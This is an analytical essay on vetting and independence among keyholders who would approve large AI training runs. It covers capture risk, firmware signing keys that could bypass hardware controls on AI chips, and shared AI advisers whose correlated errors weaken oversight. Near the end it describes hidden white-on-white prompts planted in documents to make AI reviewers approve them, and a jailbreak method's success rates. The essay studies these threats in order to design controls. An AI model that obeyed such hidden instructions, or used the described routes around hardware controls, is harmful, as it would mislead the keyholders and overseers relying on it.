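When the organisers replace a keyholder such as K9, somebody has to judge the candidates. If one body vets every candidate, it can reject people who are corrupt, deep in debt or careless, which makes each keyholder less likely to be compromised. But anyone who captures that body gains some influence over all nine keyholders.

A captured vetting body could pass only candidates who will obey the capturer. It could also threaten to withdraw its approval of a sitting keyholder, which would end their time in the post and perhaps their career. Even an honest body that applies the same criteria to everyone tends to pass similar people, who may then make the same mistakes.

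### When vetting is worth the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that vetting cuts each keyholder's chance of being captured within a year from 10% to 2%, but that there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone captures the vetting body and, through it, all nine keyholders.

Under the 5-of-9 rule, nine unvetted, independent keyholders have a 0.09% chance of giving a capturer five approvals. After vetting, the chance that five are captured separately is about one in 2.7 million, but the vetting body adds a 0.5% risk. This makes the vetted group more than five times as likely to be captured as the unvetted one. More thorough checks on individuals wouldn't help, because the 0.5% acts like the common cause in the beta-factor model.

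Vetting breaks even when the vetting body's own chance of capture is 0.09% a year, or about once in 1,120 years. If that chance stays at 0.5%, vetting pays only when each unvetted keyholder has more than about a 15% chance of falling. The result also depends on the threshold:

| Approval rule | Unvetted and independent | Vetted by one body |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2-of-9 | 23% | 1.8% |
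| 3-of-9 | 5.3% | 0.56% |
| 4-of-9 | 0.83% | 0.50% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 0.50% |
| 7-of-9 | 0.0003% | 0.50% |

With these figures, vetting helps at thresholds up to 4-of-9 and does harm from 5-of-9 upwards, because a high threshold already protects against individual failures. Vetting therefore makes more sense for nuclear weapons, which American staff handle in two-person teams. If both members of a team must go wrong, vetting cuts the risk from 1% to 0.54%.

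### What the checks cover

US agencies must decide security clearances using the 13 guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive from the Security Executive Agent, the official responsible for clearances. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, debts, alcohol, drugs, mental health, crime and the misuse of computers, among other things. According to the directive, there is "no positive test for allegiance", so investigators look for warning signs, and any doubt counts against the candidate.

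People who work with nuclear weapons must also pass the Personnel Reliability Program. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official, often the unit's commander, reviews each candidate's background investigation, health records and personnel file, and interviews the candidate in person. Drug tests are compulsory, and some staff face random lie-detector tests. Those who pass must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Candidates must be US citizens and have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", according to The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*.

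These requirements suit one country's arsenal, but nine keyholders who met them would all be under one country's law and would probably share an outlook on what they control. The Soviet Union selected even more narrowly. Abrams (1991) reports in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that it chose recruits with "sound" political backgrounds for its missile forces, and that Russians, barely half the population, held most of the sensitive nuclear posts.

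The same investigation can reveal ties that the organisers need to know about. A clearance investigator asks about foreign relatives, and would probably have found K7's parents in country P, who don't appear in any table of employers and funders. When vetting keyholders, the vetting body could record such a tie instead of rejecting the candidate, and the designers could then allow for it in the approval rule.

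### How often the checks fail

Between 1975 and 1990, the reliability programme removed 66,503 people who had already passed its screening, according to Abrams. It removed 4% to 5% of its members a year until 1983 and about 3% by 1990. Abrams attributes the fall mainly to drug testing.

Those figures can't supply the 2% in the calculation. They count only people whom supervisors caught, so they leave out unreliable people whom nobody noticed and good candidates whom the screening wrongly rejected. They also mostly measure unreliability rather than capture. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals, and the other categories were character traits, court martial, poor attitude, alcohol and negligence. A bribed officer might appear under court martial, but only after someone had discovered the bribe.

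The programme missed some dangerous people. In 1989 and early 1990, two technicians who helped control the missiles on submarines based at Bangor, in Washington state, murdered five people between them. Both were certified, and recent reviews had found no problem with either. People around one of them knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors. We can infer little about the average from two murderers among about a thousand certified staff, but the failure to report one of them shows how much the programme relies on colleagues to report each other.

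Vetted people can also fail together. In 2014, while investigating illegal drugs, the US Air Force discovered that missile launch officers had been cheating on a proficiency test. The Center for Public Integrity's *Cold damp underground cheating* reports that, of the first 34 implicated, one had texted answers to 16 others and 17 knew but kept quiet. Exchange Monitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal* gives a final count of 79 and quotes a general's view that none of them needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders had demanded perfect scores. All these officers had passed the same screening, and the same pressure led dozens of them to break the same rule.

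More checking isn't necessarily better. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), reviews of the nuclear forces found that frequent, intrusive inspections had led units to focus more on preparing for inspectors than on making sure their people were reliable. The Defense Department has since simplified the process.

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, point out that vetting can't stop an honest person from giving in to a threat. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves came to the managers' homes dressed as policemen, held their families hostage and forced the managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager as an accomplice, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan also mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow and passed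 his lie-detector tests.

### One theft, 21.5 million people

Even an honest vetting body collects information that would help someone capture the keyholders. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which kept background-investigation files for much of the US government, discovered that someone had stolen them. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Incidents*, the theft affected 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for an investigation and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. Some files included what investigators had learned in interviews, and about 5.6 million included fingerprints.

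Officials told the Press Herald that anyone OPM had investigated since 2000 was "highly likely" to be in the stolen files, and the paper noted that a foreign intelligence service could use the files to recruit spies. Although the theft did not put anyone under a foreign state's control, it may have revealed who was in debt, who had been in trouble and who had family abroad, which a recruiter would otherwise have had to find out one person at a time.

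The tax returns and bank statements that would expose a shared funder among nine keyholders would make a similar file. The vetting body could destroy the evidence after each decision and keep only the result, but later reviewers could then miss a pattern that spans several decisions. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, he had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years. Bunn and Sagan write that the army kept detailed files on officers only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved on, so nobody could trace his behaviour from one post to the next.

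### Why leaving keyholders unvetted may be worse

The calculation that favours unvetted keyholders assumes they are independent, but nobody has checked whether they are. A hidden group like KAX17 on Tor could be among them.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a hostile party secretly controls five of nine unvetted keyholders. Adding the 0.09% risk from coincidence brings the total to about 1.1%. If vetting catches four in five of these infiltrations, the 1% risk drops to 0.2%, and adding the 0.5% risk from the vetting body gives 0.7%. Vetting is then safer if it stops more than about four in ten infiltrations.

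Vetting also looks better against a capturer who seeks the cheapest approvals. In the earlier example, a capturer could buy five approvals for $5 million because five of the nine keyholders were cheap. If vetting replaced those five with people who wanted $100 million each, like the other four, five approvals would cost $500 million. Even if the capturer could instead pay the head of the vetting body $20 million to plant five candidates, that would be four times the original price.

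The 0.5% figure may also exaggerate the danger from the vetting body, which holds no keys. Someone who captured it would still have to plant candidates as seats opened or threaten people who might go to the press. The body is also publicly known, so others can audit it, unlike an undiscovered opponent. But being known is not enough, because no approval rule can guard against a body that controls all nine keyholders.

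Ignoring outlook in the assessment can also be dangerous. In 1984, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Officials then suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because it would have damaged her reputation as a secular leader. Two of the guards conspired and killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security professionals for political reasons.

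But moving every Sikh guard would have treated loyal people as suspects. A rule about who serves together might have reduced the risk without excluding anyone. The US nuclear programme, for example, doesn't let two people whose background investigations are unfinished form a two-person team.

### Several vetting bodies

The organisers could have three bodies vet three keyholders each. If each body has a 0.5% chance of capture, independently of the others, the risk under the 5-of-9 rule falls to about 0.016%, a thirtieth of the risk with one body and less than a fifth of the risk without vetting. A capturer would need two of the bodies, or one body and two more keyholders. The group would be safer than an unvetted one as long as each body's chance of capture stayed below about 1.5%. Splitting the vetting between only two bodies would not be enough, because one of them would vet at least five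 keyholders, which is enough to meet the threshold.

Using separate bodies to vet keyholders requires more investigators, and a candidate rejected by one body may try another. The bodies could share a list of rejections, but that would give them a common source of error. In a similar arrangement, NATO allies whose troops have access to American nuclear weapons must run their own reliability programmes, equivalent to the US one. Within the United States, several agencies decide on clearances, but they apply the same guidelines and record nearly all their decisions in shared databases.

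### Letting rivals nominate

In international arbitration, a private way for companies and states to settle disputes, each side usually appoints one arbitrator and an independent authority appoints the chair, as *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* explains. Each side therefore has someone it trusts on the panel, and neither controls it.

Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* gives two reasons arbitrators might favour the side that appointed them. That side may have chosen someone who already agreed with it, or the appointment itself may have influenced the arbitrator. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, tested the second by surveying professional arbitrators, randomly telling some that a party had appointed them and others that the appointment was blind. The arbitrators tended to favour the party that had appointed them. Hiding the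 source of an appointment would deal with this effect, but parties could still choose people who agreed with them.

A survey can't show how often this bias changes a real decision. *Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* (2023), which defends letting parties appoint arbitrators, calls most of the empirical claims about biased arbitrators "deeply flawed" and says that all decision-makers rely on more than the law.

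Even a modest bias among keyholders could matter a lot. Suppose three rival AI companies each nominate three of the nine keyholders, and each company's nominees always approve its runs. A company then needs only two more approvals. If each of the other six keyholders has a 10% chance of being captured, the company gets those approvals 11% of the time. If vetting has cut that chance to 2%, it gets them about 0.6% of the time.

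Rivals also have a reason to block each other's runs. An arbitration panel has to decide for one side or the other, but keyholders can withhold approval, so two companies' six nominees could stop every run by the third. The companies could instead agree to approve each other's runs. Rival nomination works best when the parties want opposite things, as the two sides in a lawsuit do, but competing AI companies may all want faster approvals.

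### Limiting what a vetting body can do

Published criteria let outsiders notice when a vetting body rejects someone who meets them. The US clearance guidelines are public, but the final decision is an "overall common sense judgment", so a biased official could reject a qualified candidate without clearly breaking a rule. The directive containing the guidelines does not itself give anyone a right to challenge the decision in court. Stricter criteria would leave less room for bias, but a planted candidate would then know exactly what to prepare.

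Drawing keyholders by lot from a large pool of qualified people stops a captured body from choosing who serves. If a capturer's people made up a fifth of the pool, a draw of nine would include five or more of them only about 2% of the time. Ancient Athens filled its council by lot and examined those chosen before they took office, and many courts choose jurors from a screened pool. The method needs an honest draw and far more qualified people than seats. The draws also have to be rare, since fifty of them would give the capturer about a 63% chance of getting five or more seats at least once. Tor limits how often users change entry relays for the same reason.

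Guaranteed pay removes the threat of a pay cut. The US Constitution, for example, forbids cutting federal judges' salaries while they are in office. The organisers could put the keyholders' pay for a whole term into a trust, but the trustee could then put pressure on all nine, unless each keyholder had a separate trustee. Guaranteed pay also does little to help a keyholder whose bank closes their account.

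Limiting keyholders to a single long term removes the threat of not being reappointed. Judges on Germany's constitutional court serve one term of up to 12 years, and in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year ones. If keyholders served nine years and one seat opened each year, a captured vetting body would need five years to place five of its own people.

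Long terms work only if the vetting body can't easily end them early. In the US nuclear programme, permanent removal needs a second official's agreement, but the certifying official alone can suspend someone for three months and extend the suspension to a year. Officials can also withdraw certification from many people at once. All 34 launch officers in the first group of cheating suspects lost their nuclear certification and had their clearances suspended, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*.

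A vetting body that could suspend five of nine keyholders could block every run under the 5-of-9 rule. If the rule instead required a majority of the remaining keyholders, the body could suspend four and start a run with three allies among the other five. A safer rule would keep the threshold at five and fill each suspended keyholder's seat by lot from people vetted by a different body.

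## How independent could keyholders to AI compute be today?

Nobody yet holds a key of this kind to AI chips, and Ansari lists the choice of signatories as an open question. The nine keyholders are invented, so their employers and funders could be chosen to fit the calculation. Real candidates would come from a small field whose companies invest in one another, supply one another and hire one another's staff.

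### Who would hold the keys?

Sastry and colleagues describe a start switch that would let chips run a workload only after every party had signed it. They worry about vetoes, since a single keyholder could block any run. They suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body as domestic keyholders, and want the keyholders to have incentives to judge the risk accurately. They don't consider whether one party could influence several keyholders.

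They do suggest that a company might protect confidential information by using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a claim about a run, such as how much computing it needs, without revealing anything else. For the claims it covered, the proof would replace the trimmed file that might mislead all nine keyholders. But all nine would have to trust the same proof software.

Other designers would have keyholders approve rules instead of individual runs. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a small processor attached to an AI chip that checks what the chip is doing and can enforce rules on it. David Dalrymple, who devised the idea, imagined several parties agreeing on a flawless rulebook that would limit what later rulebooks could contain. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of this vision are probably infeasible in early versions,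 for technical and political reasons.

In the more modest version, several parties must sign each update to the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a short program for this, which counts valid signatures until it reaches the threshold. The program ignores repeat signatures and anyone who isn't on the approved list, but five approved people with the same employer would pass.

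Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, pay more attention to ties between keyholders. Their keyholders are major states or groups of states, all of which must sign. They think a major state would reject a plain k-of-n threshold unless it had enough votes to block alone, because the others could otherwise agree on a rule that throttled its chips. (They put the number of votes needed to block at n−k, but it is n−k+1.) In a footnote, they consider giving each state several independent representatives, but predict that each state would make its representatives vote as a bloc.

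A refusal stops a run under a start switch, but in this design it can block a new safety rule, so the state most willing to take risks sets the limit for everyone. An update would also expire after, say, three months, and the chips would then lock unless some of the keyholders extended it. If an extension needed only one signature, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules but secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres, even if new rules needed more signatures.

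*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler proposal that would give each chip a licence for a limited amount of computing. A licence provider signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a public key in its memory.

| Proposal | What keyholders approve | Who they are | Approvals needed | Treatment of ties |
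|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Each very large run | Regulators, auditors or an international body | All | Good incentives, nothing on shared ties |
| *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | Updates to a chip's rules | Unspecified | k of n | Nobody can sign twice |
| Aarne and Petrie | Updates to a chip's rules | Major states or blocs | All, perhaps fewer for extensions | Each state's representatives probably vote together |
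| O'Gara and colleagues | A quantity of computing | A licence provider | One | Several providers left as an open question |

### Nine plausible candidates

Suppose a government wanted a start switch for very large training runs and chose keyholders who knew the field. The group below and the ties marked "assumed" are invented, but the ties between the named companies are real.

| Keyholder | Employer | State that can compel them | Others with possible leverage |
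|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | United States | Microsoft, Nvidia |
| 2 | Anthropic | United States | Microsoft, Nvidia |
| 3 | Microsoft, a cloud provider | United States | None listed |
| 4 | Nvidia, a chip designer | United States | None listed |
| 5 | US government's AI testing centre | United States | None listed |
| 6 | UK AI Security Institute | Britain | None listed |
| 7 | American audit firm | United States | Microsoft, its largest client (assumed) |
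| 8 | American non-profit evaluator | United States | Foundation G (assumed) |
| 9 | British non-profit evaluator | Britain | Foundation G (assumed) |

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Microsoft announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia announced one of up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Nvidia had also invested in OpenAI in 2024. The cloud and chip companies profit when the laboratories train larger models, so they are not fully independent checks on them.

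The auditor and the evaluators represent outsiders whom the industry has promised to admit. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six American companies, including Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors. If each company pays its own auditor, the auditor will depend on its client for income, much as accountants do, and one firm may audit several of the six. Evaluators can avoid some of this dependence. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits.

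Former colleagues would be hard to avoid among keyholders. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist at Britain's institute, and Paul Christiano ran a team at OpenAI before he joined the American one in 2024. Five of the 19 people who wrote the start-switch proposal, including Sastry, gave OpenAI as an affiliation. This doesn't show that they would approve a bad run for an old employer, and experience inside a laboratory helps people to recognise a dangerous run. But having worked at the same laboratories does make a shared outlook more likely, and counting employers and funders would not reveal that outlook.

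The United States has leverage over seven of the nine. It can also put pressure on the companies that make the chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few firms dominate the supply chain and that most of them are in countries allied with the United States. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machinery. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. An order to approve a run would be legally different from a ban on sales, and the dispute over Apple's software did not settle whether American courts can compel such a signature. The last row of the next table assumes that they can.

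The table gives the smallest number of capturers who could together supply enough approvals. Each row includes the ties in the row above and adds more.

| Ties that count | Five approvals | Seven approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Present employers | 5 | 7 |
| Stakes over 20%, largest clients, main funders | 2 (Microsoft and G) | 4 |
| Any investment | 2 | 3 (Microsoft, Nvidia and G) |
| State power | 1 (United States) | 1 (United States) |

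The middle rows probably exaggerate the danger. A 27% stake doesn't let Microsoft give orders to OpenAI's staff, and Nvidia's much smaller stake in Anthropic gives it even less influence. The last row depends on one assumption about American law, and if that assumption is right, raising the threshold from five to seven achieves nothing.

Choosing better keyholders could make capture a good deal harder. Suppose officials or auditors from three other countries, with no ties to the other keyholders, replaced those from Microsoft, Nvidia and the audit firm. The United States would then reach four keyholders, one short of the number it needs. Capture by private parties would take four of them in the second row and three in the third, instead of two. However, the new keyholders would know less about training runs and would depend more on the company's file and any advice they could get.

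### The key that is not on the list

Nine signatures protect the chips only as long as the chips check them. That check is part of the firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. Ansari reports that Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 chip at the factory, and that the chip verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts. For ordinary devices, the manufacturer normally signs the firmware with its private key.

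Suppose a company director wants a forbidden run and obtains one properly signed firmware version that leaves out the check for keyholders' approval. The chips accept it, and the run begins without anyone asking or deceiving the keyholders. Whoever controls the firmware signature can bypass all nine keyholders, so the count of capturers is 1 for any choice of members and any threshold.

Signing keys sometimes leak. In February 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia and published two of its certificates for signing software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some programs signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware. In 2023 another group leaked keys that the Taiwanese computer maker MSI used to sign firmware for dozens of products. Neither leak involved keys for AI chips. A government might not need to steal a key, since it could seek a court order requiring a company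 to sign software, as the US government did with Apple in 2016.

The main defence in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is to require several signatures for firmware updates too. An update can change who approves later ones, so under a 5-of-9 rule, five keyholders could use a single update to remove the other four permanently. The report suggests requiring more signatures for changes to the whole system than for small adjustments, which would make such a takeover harder.

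Sharing the update key of the small guarantee processor also leaves the main chip under its maker's control. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors, one of which has access to everything on the chip. If the maker rewrote that processor's firmware, the chip might send the guarantee processor false readings. The guarantee processor could compare several sources, such as power use and network traffic, which would make it harder to keep false readings consistent.

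A dedicated device would take two to four years, even if it proved easy to fit to current hardware. Designers could save years by putting the guarantee on processors already in the chips, but they would need the manufacturer's help. The fastest route therefore relies most on the manufacturer's signature, the only one that the nine keyholders can't check.

Control over updates also has to start from an honest chip. In Aarne and Petrie's design, workers load the keyholders' public keys during assembly, so a dishonest factory could load different ones. They propose that representatives of each bloc watch production, that somebody other than the maker test every guarantee processor, and that inspectors take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If inspectors always recognise a doctored chip, the protection depends on how many the attacker needs:

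| Doctored chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

Sampling should therefore catch a factory that tampers with enough chips for a very large run. It would do little against theft, because extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device. It also does nothing about a firmware update that the maker signs after the chips leave the factory, so the two defences only work together.

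The most direct way to avoid relying on a single trusted maker is to use more than one. Aarne and Petrie describe chips with two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs, which lock the device if their outputs differ. An attacker would have to compromise both processors instead of one, and a country in neither bloc could trust the chips as long as the blocs didn't collude. Aarne and Petrie think an increase in cost from 5% to 10% would be bearable. But either bloc could lock every chip by making its processor's output differ. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests three processors that decide by vote, which would tolerate one faulty processor. In both designs, all the processors still need a casing that nobody can open unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's casing inside the other's.

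None of these designs exists yet for a start switch, so an organiser who wanted nine keyholders on today's chips would also have to trust the chip maker.

### Nine keyholders, one adviser

Keyholders who have to judge a long technical file will probably ask an AI model for help. If all nine ask the same model, they will all be exposed to its mistakes.

Using different models helps less than it seems to. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on exam questions and on matching CVs to jobs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match only a third of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great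 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In Kohli's 2026 panel, the nine models were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

These experiments used questions with known answers. No one has measured how often models miss the same danger in a proposed training run, so the effect on keyholders is a guess. As an illustration, suppose each keyholder wrongly approves 20% of dangerous runs when judging alone, and an AI adviser misses 10%. Each keyholder accepts the adviser's verdict 60% of the time and otherwise judges alone. In the rows with two advisers, five keyholders use one and four use the other.

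| How the nine decide | One keyholder approves a dangerous run | At least five approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone, independently | 20% | 2.0% |
| One shared adviser | 14% | 8.8% |
| Two advisers, errors correlated at 0.39 | 14% | 5.9% |
| Two advisers, unrelated errors | 14% | 4.0% |

The adviser improves every keyholder's judgment but makes the group more than four times as likely to approve a dangerous run. Consulting it is sensible for each person, so nobody in the group would see a reason to stop. The correlation of 0.39 is the average from Kohli's panel, which did a different task. The first row also understates the risk, because nine people who read the same file are never fully independent. If their errors were already strongly correlated, a good adviser could help the group as well.

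A dishonest company could exploit a shared AI adviser. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers, with lead authors from 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions for AI models to review them positively. The text was white on white or too small to read. A company could hide a similar instruction in the file that goes to all nine keyholders, who would not see it.

Different models may resist such tricks to different degrees. When Andy Zou and colleagues tested a method for overriding models' safety training in 2023, it worked in 66% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 and 2% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude 2. Both models are now out of date, but the gap suggests that using a mix of advisers offers some protection against an attack, even if it offers less against honest mistakes. Keyholders could also record a verdict before they see any advice and explain any later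 change in writing. The organisers would then have nine separate judgements to compare with the final vote.

### Is a flawed group still better than one decision-maker?

Even when its members share one adviser, the group in the table approves 8.8% of dangerous runs, compared with 14% for a single keyholder with the same adviser. Defenders of multi-party control can reasonably argue that imperfect independence is no reason to reject it.

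How keyholders change the risk of capture depends on who could start the run before they existed. A company director who could once start it alone would now need outsiders' approval. The US government may be able to get all the approvals it needs from the nine candidates, but it could probably put the same pressure on the director of an American company, so the keyholders would give it little power it lacked.

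The result is different for a French company that trains a model in France. If that run needed the approval of the same nine people, the United States would gain the power to start or stop it. A cloud service that stored five of the keys would gain a similar power over every run. Sharing control makes wrongful approval by a capturer less likely overall only if it doesn't give the power to start runs to someone more dangerous than the people who held it before. On these counts, no private party among the nine candidates gains that power, since even Microsoft reaches only four keyholders. Whoever signs the chips' firmware could already bypass any software lock on them, so the group doesn't change that power.

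The comparison also assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppose a regulator inspects runs before they start and stops half of the dangerous ones. One decision-maker with an AI adviser would then let through 7% of dangerous runs. If the regulator dropped the inspections because nine keyholders seemed safe enough, the share let through would rise to 8.8%.
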